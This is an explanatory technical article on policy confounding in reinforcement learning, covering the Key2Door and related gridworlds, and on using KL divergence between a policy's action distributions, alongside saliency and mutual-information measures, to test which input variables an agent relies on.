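# Comparing a policy's action distributions across observations to test which variables a reinforcement learning agent relies on

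## Background: how an agent can succeed while ignoring what matters

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment earn it reward. A trained agent usually uses only part of its input. A researcher can find out which parts still affect its behaviour by giving it two observations that differ in one respect and comparing the probabilities it assigns to each action. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) made this comparison in a small maze to check whether agents had stopped using a signal they needed. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) extended it to three gridworlds, which are environments made up of a few cells on a grid.

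Both papers deal with policy confounding, in which an agent's own habits can make important information look redundant. Suau and colleagues presented the first paper at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024, where it won an award for scientific understanding. They designed the three gridworlds to expose the problem, and the direct evidence that comparing action distributions works as a check on policy confounding comes only from those gridworlds.

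### States, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent in its environment is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists its main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and action, and a reward function that returns a number for each step. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, the earlier history does not help predict the next state and reward.

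In the work on policy confounding, a state is a combination of values of several variables, or factors. For example, "location 3, no key" and "location 3, with key" are different states. The environment is partially observable when the agent's observation leaves out part of the state. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek then treat the whole history of observations and actions as the state, which restores the Markov property.

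A policy is the function that gives the probability of each action for a given observation or history. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the actions at every state. With two actions, a policy might give probability 0.9 to moving right and 0.1 to moving left in one state, and the reverse in another. Recording only the agent's moves loses much of this information, since a policy that gives 0.6 to moving right and one that gives 0.99 will often make the same move.

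The agent's aim is to collect as large a return as it can. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the discounted sum of future rewards, which in the usual notation is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suau sets it to 0.99 in his experiments, so a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

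An agent can store its policy in a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, so learning about one state doesn't change the entries for others. Tables become unworkable when there are many variables, so most modern agents instead use a neural network, which computes the action probabilities from the variables with one shared set of weights. If the weights on a variable come to have no effect, the network treats all states that differ only in that variable alike. This is often desirable, because a task may supply dozens of variables of which three matter, and a network that ignores the rest has less to learn. But the network learns only from the states that occur in training, and in those states a variable that happens to be redundant can be indistinguishable from one that is irrelevant to the task.

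### The Key2Door corridor

Suau illustrates the difficulty with a gridworld called Key2Door, a corridor with locations numbered 0 to 6, a key at the left end and a door at the right. The agent observes its location $L$ and a bit $X$ that equals 1 if it holds the key and 0 otherwise. It can move left or right. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the door with the key, 0 for reaching it without the key, and −0.01 for each time step, so the shortest successful route is the best one. In training, the agent always starts at location 2.

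Under the best policy, the agent goes left from location 2 to fetch the key, then walks the length of the corridor to the door. It passes through locations 1 and 2 twice, first without the key and then with it, and the correct move is different each time, so it has to consult the key bit there. An agent following this policy is only ever at locations 3 to 6 when it has the key, so it can move right at each of them regardless of the key bit without doing any worse.

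Suppose an experimenter starts the agent at location 6 without the key. The agent should move left, all the way back along the corridor. An agent that relies on location alone moves right, reaches the door without the key and earns nothing.

To show how location becomes a stand-in for the key, Suau ran five policies over many episodes. Each policy takes the best action with a fixed probability. He counted how often the agent had the key when it was at location 6. He also calculated the value of each action there, meaning the expected return if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy. Moving right without the key has a value of 0 under all five policies.

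| Probability of taking the best action | Probability of having the key at location 6 | Value of turning left at location 6 without the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.274 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.759 |

Even an agent that moves at random has the key on 83% of its visits to location 6, presumably because it starts close to the key and far from the door. As the policy improves, visits without the key almost disappear, but the last column shows that an agent making such a visit would gain more by turning back. The situation in which the key bit matters therefore becomes rarer in the training data, while a mistake in that bit becomes more harmful.

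The five policies can see the key bit when they choose their best action, and the bit becomes redundant near the end of the corridor because they use it near the start. Training then no longer penalises the network for ignoring the bit near the end, though it doesn't force the network to do so. Suau and colleagues expect this problem mostly late in training, once the agent has settled on one policy and repeatedly sees the same few trajectories. The network may then lose what it had learned about the variable under earlier, more varied policies.

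The 2023 and 2025 versions of Key2Door differ in what the agent observes. In the 2023 version, the observation hides the key, so the agent has to remember where it has been. The 2025 version includes the key bit in the observation, so an agent that ignores it is ignoring information it can observe directly.

### What a representation has to keep

Both papers state the problem in terms of state representations. A state representation $\Phi$ is a function that maps each state to the values of the subset of its variables that the agent keeps. States that $\Phi$ maps to the same value form an equivalence class, and an agent that acts on the representation treats them alike. In Key2Door, the representation $\Phi(s) = l$ keeps the location and discards the key bit, so "location 6 with the key" and "location 6 without the key" are in the same class.

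Some representations discard too much. Suau and colleagues call a representation Markov if it meets two conditions. In a notation slightly simpler than theirs, the conditions must hold for any two states $s$ and $u$ in the same equivalence class, any action $a$ and any class $C$:

$$R(s, a) = R(u, a)$$

$$\sum_{x \in C} T(x \mid s, a) = \sum_{x \in C} T(x \mid u, a)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $T$ is the transition function, so each sum is the probability that the next state is in $C$. The first condition requires all states in a class to give the same reward for the same action. The second requires them to lead to each next class with the same probability. If both hold, the representation predicts rewards and transitions as well as the full state does, whatever policy the agent follows.

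In Key2Door, location alone fails the first condition only at location 6, where moving right earns +1 or 0 depending on whether the agent has the key. A representation that discards the key bit in the middle of the corridor but includes it at location 6 fails the second condition, because whether the agent arrives there with the key depends on whether it had the key earlier. The representation therefore has to keep the bit all the way to location 6.

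Suau (2025) calls a Markov representation a causal state representation because it must include all the factors that govern rewards and transitions. The term is slightly misleading, since a Markov representation can also include unnecessary variables. The full state, for example, is always Markov, whether or not all of its variables are needed. Suau and colleagues call a Markov representation minimal if removing any variable would break one of the two conditions.

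They then weaken the definition. A representation is Markov under a particular policy $\pi$ (they write $\pi$-Markov) if the two conditions hold for the states $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. A $\pi$-Markov representation can need far fewer variables. In their extreme example, the policy makes the agent stay put, and the representation can be empty because the agent always receives the same reward and never leaves its initial state. In Key2Door, under the best policy, location alone satisfies the weaker definition from location 3 onward.

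Suau and colleagues acknowledge that dropping variables in this way has advantages when memory, computing power or data are short. It harms the agent's performance only when something pushes the agent off its usual path.

### Policy confounding and the do-operator

Location predicts different things depending on whether a good agent happens to be there or someone put it there. The do-operator, from causal inference, marks this difference. $L = 6$ means that we observe the agent at location 6, while $\mathrm{do}(L = 6)$ means that we intervene and set its location to 6.

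With this notation Suau and colleagues define policy confounding. Write $z$ for the value that a state representation $\Phi$ gives to the current state, and $z'$ for the value that it gives to the next one. A policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some $z$, $z'$ and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(z, a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(z), a)$$

or

$$P^{\pi}(z' \mid z, a) \neq P^{\pi}(z' \mid \mathrm{do}(z), a)$$

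The left side of each line covers only the states the policy visits, while the right side covers every state that shares the same value of $\Phi$, including those the policy never visits.

Suau's Key2Door example shows how a policy can confound a representation that keeps only the agent's location. Someone who watches a well-trained agent reach location 6 can confidently predict a reward of +1 for moving right, because an agent following the best policy has the key by then. Someone who places the agent at location 6 can predict only that the reward will be +1 or 0, because the agent may not have the key. (Suau's text prints ±1 for this second case, which does not fit the rewards he gives for Key2Door.) The policy confounds the representation because these two predictions differ.

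The policy is a confounder in the statistical sense of a common cause. It determines both whether the agent fetches the key and when it walks to the right-hand end of the corridor. Having the key and being at location 6 are therefore correlated in the data, even though being at location 6 does not give the agent the key. If the agent chose its actions by coin flip, its location would still carry some information about the key, as the first row of the table shows, but would no longer be enough to determine whether the agent has it.

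Suau and colleagues also prove that a policy-specific representation can use fewer variables than a minimal one only if it is confounded. Suppose, for contradiction, that a representation is Markov under $\pi$, uses fewer variables than a minimal representation, and is free of confounding. Then observing its variables and setting them lead to the same predictions, so the predictions hold for every state in each class, including those the policy never visits. The representation is therefore Markov in general, not just under $\pi$, which contradicts the definition of a minimal representation as one that contains no smaller Markov representation.

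These definitions are exact, but a trained agent may meet them only approximately. A policy that takes the best action nine times in ten occasionally reaches location 6 without the key, so location alone is not strictly Markov under that policy. But the network learns from samples, and a state that makes up a thousandth or less of the visits to location 6 may hardly appear in the batches of experience that update the weights. Theory alone therefore cannot show whether a given agent still uses the key bit at location 6, and one has to examine the agent.

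### Leaving the usual path

Suau and colleagues use the term "out-of-trajectory generalization" for acting well in states that are possible in the training environment but that the trained policy rarely or never visits. They distinguish it from the broader problem of out-of-distribution generalization, where the environment has new rewards, observations or dynamics. In their example, an office robot fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. One day the corridor is blocked, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper. The route through the printer room was available all along, whereas a wet floor or an order for a glass of water would be new to the environment.

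Location 6 without the key is like the printer room. An agent in the training version of Key2Door could reach that state by walking right from location 2. Starting the agent there changes where the episode begins but not the rules of the corridor.

In much of the work on misleading cues in reinforcement learning, the experimenter supplies the cue. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a control task with 4 core variables that matter and 8 spurious ones, which correlate with the best actions in training but become noise at test time. The remedy there is to withhold the spurious variables from the policy network. That remedy isn't available in Key2Door, where location stands in for the key, because the agent needs to know its location. Only the link between location and the key is spurious, and the agent's own policy creates that link.

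### When a timer replaces a location

In Key2Door, the agent drops a variable and relies on others that it needed anyway. Policy confounding can also add an unnecessary variable to the representation. Suau and colleagues show this with "Watch the Time", a gridworld in which the agent walks from a start cell to a goal cell. The goal gives a reward of +1, and certain pink cells on the way give a reward of -0.1 each. The agent observes its location and the current time step.

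If the agent moves at random, the time step is useless for predicting reward, because after ten steps the agent could be in many places. The time step is then what the paper calls a superfluous variable, one that appears in no minimal representation. But under a fixed policy with no randomness, the agent always starts in the same cell and makes the same moves, so the number ten identifies the cell it has reached. The time step alone is then a valid representation under that policy, and the agent can choose every move from it without using its location. If such an agent is held still for one step, it will make every later turn one cell too soon.

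The example is based on an observation in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song and colleagues trained an agent on 47 levels of the game and used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard, as well as clouds and background textures, which scroll backward as the character runs forward. All of these track progress through a level without affecting it. Suau and colleagues later interpreted the finding as a case of policy confounding, which is plausible, but the Sonic experiment had a different purpose.

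A test of what an agent relies on must therefore look for two kinds of fault. The agent's behaviour may fail to change with a variable that should affect it, such as the key bit at location 6, or it may change with a variable that should make no difference, such as the timer. Ruling out one fault does not rule out the other, since an agent might respond correctly to the key and still base some of its turns on the timer.

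### What a return leaves open

Moving the agent off its usual path and seeing how well it does can reveal either fault. This is a sound test of whether the agent generalizes, but a poor guide to why it fails. Suppose an agent starts at location 6 without the key, moves right and earns nothing. It may have stopped using the key bit there, or the bit may still affect its action probabilities, but too weakly to make it turn around because the network has had so little practice with that state. The agent makes the same wrong move and receives the same return in both cases.

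High returns also don't show which variables an agent relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the frames of three Atari games and trained agents to predict an expert player's moves. The pixels were informative for one group and random for a control group, which had to learn from the game itself. By the end of training, every agent scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but saliency maps clearly distinguished them.

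The results of Suau and colleagues had the same gap. Their agents' returns fell when a change to the maze forced them off their preferred routes, but this left room for doubt about whether policy confounding was the cause. So they gave the policy network two inputs that differed in only one variable and compared the resulting action probabilities using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The corresponding test in Key2Door is to measure how much the probabilities of moving left and right at location 6 change when the key bit goes from 1 to 0.

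## Measuring how much a policy changes when one variable changes

Suau and colleagues describe the KL divergence between a policy's action probabilities for the two inputs (policy KL) as a proxy for how much the agent attends to a variable in each state. This description is fair if "attends to" means only that the variable changes the action probabilities, because the calculation uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

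### The procedure

An experimenter with access to the policy network can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the variable to test, such as the key bit.
2. Run the agent and record the inputs its network receives. If the task requires memory, each input includes the recent history.
3. Copy each input and change the chosen variable in the copy, leaving the rest alone.
4. Feed both versions to the same network and read off the two action distributions, $p$ for the original input and $q$ for the changed one.
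5. Compute the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$.
6. Average the divergences over many episodes, separately for each state or location.
7. Repeat with checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training.

The divergence in step 5 is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{a} p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

where the sum runs over all the actions available to the agent. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

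Suau followed this procedure in the Frozen T-Maze, a gridworld in which a coloured signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to head for. He queried the network with the agent's stack of past observations, flipped the signal bit, queried the network again, and averaged the divergence at each cell over 100 evaluation episodes. This produced one heatmap of the maze per checkpoint. Some of the changed inputs in step 3 describe situations that could never occur, so they need care.

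In step 4 the experimenter reads the probabilities directly from the network, so there is no sampling error. Someone who only counted the agent's moves would need thousands of visits to a location to tell a probability of 0.51 from one of 0.49.

The order of steps 5 and 6 also matters, because averaging the distributions before comparing them can hide an effect. Suppose flipping a bit lowers the probability of moving right from 0.9 to 0.1 in half of the recorded inputs and raises it from 0.1 to 0.9 in the other half. Each pair has a divergence of about 1.76, but an experimenter who averaged the distributions first would compare 0.5 with 0.5 and find no difference. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) rules out two common measures of causal effect for this reason. In its example, an output equals 1 when exactly one of two random bits equals 1. Changing either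 bit always changes the output but doesn't affect the output's overall statistics.

### What the numbers mean

With natural logarithms, the unit of the divergence is the nat. Dividing by $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, converts nats to bits.

Take an agent that can only move left or right, and suppose it moves right with probability 0.95 when it has the key and 0.05 when it doesn't. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 2.80 - 0.15 = 2.65$$

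If removing the key only lowers the probability of moving right from 0.95 to 0.90, the divergence is about 0.017, and the agent still prefers to move right. But the preferred action can change even when the divergence is small. If an agent moves right with probability 0.51 with the key and 0.49 without it, the divergence is only 0.0008, yet its preferred action flips. This makes little difference if the agent samples its moves from these probabilities. If the experimenter makes it always take the most probable action, as some evaluations do, removing the key makes it choose the opposite move every time.

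The divergence also measures how quickly an observer can infer the variable from the agent's moves. Suppose the agent has the key and the observer is trying to determine whether it does. On average, each move raises the log odds that the agent has the key by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. At 2.65 nats, a typical move multiplies the odds by about 14. At 0.0008 nats, the observer needs about 1,250 moves to gain one nat of evidence.

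KL divergence is not symmetric. If $p$ is (0.99, 0.01) and $q$ is (0.5, 0.5), then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is about 0.64 and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is about 1.61. The formula takes the log ratio of each action's two probabilities and weights it by the action's probability under the first distribution. The second action is 50 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$, and this ratio gets a weight of 0.5 in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ but only 0.01 in $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$.

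It makes sense to put the original input first in the divergence, because the average then covers the actions the agent would really take. Suau and colleagues switched the signal both from green to purple and from purple to green, which partly deals with the asymmetry. But this differs from computing both divergences for one pair of inputs, because agents that received different signals may also have different histories.

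### How confidence distorts the scale

Policy networks for discrete actions usually compute a score for each action, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits. A gap of 2.5 gives the preferred action a probability of about 0.92, while a gap of 15 gives it a probability within a millionth of 1.

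If changing a variable reduces the gap from 20 to 15, the divergence is only about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, because the preferred action's probability is almost exactly 1 both before and after the change. If the change instead moves the gap from 2.5 to −2.5, the divergence is about 2.1. The gap falls by 5 in both cases, but the second divergence is about seven million times as large.

For a small change $\delta$ in the gap, a simple approximation shows where this comes from:

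$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, p(1-p)\, \delta^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability of one of the two actions. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the agent chooses each action with probability 0.5, and 0.0099 when it chooses one with probability 0.99. The same small change in the logits therefore has about 25 times less effect on the divergence when $p$ is 0.99. A policy is saturated when this factor is close to zero.

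The near-zero divergence of a saturated policy correctly describes its behaviour, since the agent will do the same thing whichever value the variable takes. But the variable can still affect the network. A variable that lowers the logit gap from 20 to 15 has a large effect on the network's scores, and that effect could become visible if further training made the policy less confident.

Policies usually become more confident during training, so a drop in policy KL from one checkpoint to a later one is ambiguous. The variable may have lost its influence on the logits, or it may influence them as much as before while the policy has saturated. The same problem affects comparisons between two training methods if one produces more confident policies.

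Confidence can also increase the divergence. Suppose an agent makes a certain move with probability 0.01, and changing a variable reduces this to one in a million. The divergence is about 0.082, nearly five times as large as for the agent whose probability of moving right fell from 0.95 to 0.90, even though the change affects only about one move in a hundred rather than one in twenty. This happens because KL divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities, which can be very large for actions the agent almost never takes. If $q$ gives probability zero to an action that $p$ allows, the divergence is infinite. In theory a softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a computer may round a tiny probability down to zero, so it is safer to calculate with log probabilities throughout.

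### Continuous actions and value-based agents

A robot arm or a steering wheel needs actions from a continuous range. Policies for such tasks often output the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution and draw the action from it. If the two inputs give means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

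If a variable shifts the mean steering angle by 0.2, the divergence is 0.08 when the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 2 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. The standard deviation represents exploration noise, which training often reduces, so the divergence can grow 25-fold while the variable's effect on the average action stays the same. Saturation is the opposite problem, in which growing confidence hides an effect. Reporting the difference between the means in the units of the action avoids the inflated divergence. Suau's analysis assumes discrete actions, and all his experiments use them.

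Agents that learn values have no action distribution to compare. DQN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, estimates the return from each action (its Q-value) and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. To get probabilities, the experimenter has to choose a number called the temperature, divide the Q-values by it, and pass the results through a softmax.

The choice of softmax temperature can determine the result. For the Key2Door policy that takes the best action nine times in ten, Suau calculated exact values at location 6. With the key, moving left is worth 0.950 and moving right is worth 1. Without the key, moving left is worth 0.759 and moving right is worth 0. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives moving right a probability of 0.51 with the key and 0.32 without it, for a divergence of 0.08. At a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.0005, and the divergence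 is about 4.1. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would behave identically at both temperatures, so the fifty-fold difference in divergence reflects only the experimenter's choice of temperature.

Suau and colleagues trained agents with DQN and with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy network directly, but published policy KL maps only for PPO. They would have had to pick a temperature to make comparable maps for the DQN agents. Comparing the Q-values directly would avoid this choice. For example, the advantage of right over left falls from 0.05 to −0.759 without the key.

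### Other distances between action distributions

Several other measures could take the place of KL divergence in step 5. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and is easy to interpret: 0.05 means that changing the variable needs to alter no more than one move in twenty. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average $m = (p + q)/2$:

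$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

It is symmetric and never exceeds $\ln 2$. The table applies these measures to the two-action examples.

| Probability of moving right, original and changed input | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, p)$ | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
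| 0.95 and 0.05 | 2.65 | 2.65 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.021 | 0.05 | 0.0046 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Logit gaps of 20 and 15 | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Logit gaps of 2.5 and −2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence are both symmetric and limit the influence of very rare actions. They don't help with saturation, because they depend only on the action probabilities, which barely change in a saturated policy. None of the columns singles out the third row, where the preferred action flips, so an experimenter who cares about flips has to count them separately.

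KL divergence has some advantages for measuring how much a policy changes, but none is decisive. It is familiar in reinforcement learning and easy to compute from a policy's output. A small KL divergence also guarantees a small total variation, which is at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. Total variation is probably the better choice for a reader who wants to know how often the agent would act differently.

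### Scores from saliency maps

Researchers who drew saliency maps for game-playing agents had already been comparing a policy's outputs before and after a change to its input. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, the change is a blur over a small patch of the screen, and the score for the patch is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \| z(I) - z(I') \|^2$$

where $z(I)$ and $z(I')$ are the network's logits for the original and blurred screens. Greydanus and colleagues used logits instead of probabilities because the resulting maps were sharper. Later papers sometimes print the formula with the policy $\pi$ in place of the logits, which makes it look like a squared difference between probabilities.

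The distinction matters because logits don't saturate. If two logits contribute equally to the change in the gap between them, the score is 6.25 whether the gap falls from 20 to 15 or from 2.5 to −2.5. This may be why the maps were sharper. But the score can also be large when the policy has not changed. Adding 3 to both logits leaves every action probability the same but gives a score of 9.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, objected that this kind of score mixes changes to all the actions, when the viewer of a saliency map usually wants to know why the agent chose one of them. In one of their chess examples, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap the opponent's rook and queen. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive but is irrelevant to the move Stockfish chose. A score that pools all the moves still marks the pawn as important.

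Their alternative, SARFA, starts with a softmax over the agent's Q-values. It first measures how far the change to the input lowers the probability of the chosen action, a quantity they call $\Delta p$. It then removes the chosen action, rescales the probabilities of the remaining actions to sum to 1, and computes the KL divergence between the rescaled distributions for the changed and original inputs. The two parts combine as follows:

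$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}}, \qquad S = \frac{2 K \Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

In SARFA, a feature's effect on the relative probabilities of the other actions therefore lowers its score, whereas in Suau's work that effect raises the policy KL and is evidence that the policy depends on the feature. Suppose the change lowers the probability of the chosen action by 0.4. If the remaining actions keep their relative probabilities, their KL divergence is 0 and the SARFA score is 0.57. A KL divergence of 1 lowers the score to 0.44, and a KL divergence of 4 lowers it to 0.27.

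The difference almost disappears in a corridor with two actions. Removing the chosen action leaves only one, so the divergence is always zero and SARFA's score depends only on $\Delta p$.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players, who solved 72% of the puzzles correctly with SARFA maps, 57% without a map and 41% with maps drawn by the method of Greydanus and colleagues. This shows that SARFA maps helped people find good moves, but not that the maps correctly identify what the agent relied on.

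Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, examined that second question using DQN agents for four games. They replaced each network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. This should drastically change a faithful saliency map. Maps based on the score of Greydanus and colleagues changed little when the output layer was randomized, but they changed much more after Huber and colleagues altered the formula to consider only the chosen action. Huber and colleagues concluded that this supported the criticism by Puri and colleagues.

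Huber and colleagues also started from a fully obscured screen and uncovered pixels in each map's order of importance, to see how quickly the agent's values recovered. When they obscured the screen in black, SARFA did best in three of the four games at finding the pixels that made the chosen action better than the others. It did worse at finding pixels that affected the agent's estimate of the whole situation, such as the score display. With random noise instead of black, random maps beat the standard version of every method in two games on the comparison between actions. They concluded that no method suits every case.

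The benchmark did not test the policy KL, so its results do not directly discredit that measure. A DQN agent's outputs also contain an estimate of how good the current situation is. A squared difference picks up changes in that estimate, while a softmax cancels any change that is the same for all actions. Pooling the actions is also appropriate when the question is whether a policy depends on a variable at all. But the benchmark shows that two reasonable formulas can rank the same features differently, so the choice of formula needs justification.

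### Averages and mutual information

Comparing a pair of values works well for a variable that has only two, such as the key bit. A timer has many values, so the results for different pairs need to be combined. One solution is to compare the policy for each value with the average policy over all values.

Let $x$ be a value of the variable $X$, let $c$ stand for the rest of the input, and give each value a weight $w(x)$ so that the weights add up to 1. The mean policy is

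$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid c) = \sum_x w(x)\, \pi(a \mid c, x)$$

The average divergence from it is

$$\sum_x w(x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid c)\big) = \sum_{x, a} w(x)\, \pi(a \mid c, x) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid c, x)}{\bar{\pi}(a \mid c)}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by $w(x)$ changes nothing, but turns the right side into

$$\sum_{x, a} w(x)\, \pi(a \mid c, x) \ln \frac{w(x)\, \pi(a \mid c, x)}{w(x)\, \bar{\pi}(a \mid c)} = I(A; X \mid C = c)$$

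The numerator is now the joint probability of the value $x$ and the action $a$. The denominator is what that probability would be if the action did not depend on the variable. The expression is therefore the mutual information between the variable and the action, which measures how much one learns about either by seeing the other. Averaging over $c$ gives the conditional mutual information $I(A; X \mid C)$.

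For two values with equal weights, the formula is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The 0.49 in the first row of the table means that if a coin flip sets the key bit, a single move by the agent reveals 0.49 nats about it, or 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. Suau reports the KL divergence between the two members of a pair, which is not a mutual information, has no upper limit and doesn't depend on any weights.

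The weights matter a great deal for policy confounding. Suppose the agent at location 6 moves right with probability 0.95 with the key and 0.05 without it, so it clearly uses the key bit. With equal weights on the two cases, the mutual information between the bit and the action is about 0.49 nats. If the weights instead match how often a good agent has the key at location 6, say 0.999 to 0.001, the mutual information is only 0.0026 nats. The same policy gets a result almost 200 times smaller because a good agent is so rarely at location 6 without the key.

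Janzing and colleagues describe this as the difference between factual and potential influence. Factual influence is the mutual information under the observed frequencies. Potential influence is the channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any choice of weights could produce. They prefer the factual measure, partly because data about rare values are too sparse to estimate their effects well. This concern mostly doesn't apply to a policy network, because an experimenter can query it with a rare input as easily as with a common one. Out-of-trajectory generalization also concerns these rare inputs, so equal weights are more useful here.

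In the extreme case, an agent following a deterministic policy always has the key when it is at location 6. The observed weights are then 1 and 0, and the conditional mutual information is zero no matter how strongly the network responds to the bit. Janzing and colleagues raise the general problem that if one cause is a copy of another, conditioning on the copy hides the influence of the original.

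Their own measure, causal strength, deals with it by imagining that someone cuts the connection between the variable and its effect, and feeds the effect a random value drawn from the variable's overall distribution instead. The strength is the KL divergence between the joint distributions before and after the cut. For a policy, this works out as

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to A} = \sum_{c, x} P(c, x)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{x'} P(x')\, \pi(\cdot \mid c, x')\Big)$$

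The replacement values $x'$ occur with their overall frequency $P(x')$, not their frequency at that location. If the agent has the key on 70% of all its steps, the mean policy at location 6 assigns probability 0.68 to moving right, and the divergence there is 0.22 nats instead of zero. Causal strength is never smaller than the conditional mutual information, and equals it if the variable is independent of the rest of the input.

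But it still weights each location by how often the agent visits it with each value of the bit, so it can't replace looking at the locations one by one. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) adds that causal strength doesn't divide an effect among its causes. A strength of 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the location would not mean that the location accounts for two thirds of the agent's behaviour.

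Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), apply the same mathematics to what actions do to the environment. A robot arm can move an object only when the two are close enough to touch, and they wanted to detect those situations. For a state $s$ and an object whose next state is $S'_j$, they define

$$C^j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(S'_j \mid s, a) \,\|\, P(S'_j \mid s)\big) \big]$$

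Here the action replaces the variable, and the object's next state replaces the action. In a simulated task where an arm picks up an object, the measure scored 0.97 at separating states where the action influences the object from states where it doesn't, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A detector based on contact between the arm and the object scored 0.79.

Seitzer and colleagues give every action the same weight. They justify this by proving that if every action has positive weight and the measure is zero, the agent has no influence on the object in that state under any policy. Similarly, an average of zero rules out any dependence of a policy on a variable in a given context only if every value of the variable has positive weight. Weighting values by how often they occur in the agent's own experience does not guarantee this.

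Their calculation is harder than the one for a policy because they have to learn a model of the environment to get the probabilities and then approximate the divergence. A policy network with discrete actions gives its probabilities exactly. The general expression in their supplement has the ratio in its logarithmic term upside down, so anyone adapting it to Gaussian policies would need to correct it unless the two standard deviations are equal.

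Other researchers have since used the measure or variants of it. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) uses it unchanged to predict which objects an action affects. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) replaces the action with one variable of the current state, and compares predictions of another variable's next value made with and without the first. These papers support the general idea of measuring influence by an average KL divergence, but they provide no evidence about policy confounding because they measure effects on the environment instead of on the agent's choices.

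### What to report with the number

A policy KL of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the divergence and the base of the logarithm. Neither paper on policy confounding states these in its text. Readers can still compare cells within one of their heatmaps, provided that all cells use the same convention, but they can't convert the colours into definite changes in probability.

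The entropy of the policy at each state, $-\sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$, helps to identify saturation. With two actions, it is 0.69 nats when both are equally likely and 0.056 when one has probability 0.99. A low policy KL in a high-entropy state means that the variable makes little difference to the policy, even though the action probabilities could easily have shifted. When entropy is almost zero, the same KL doesn't show whether the variable still affects the logits, but reporting the change in the logit gap would.

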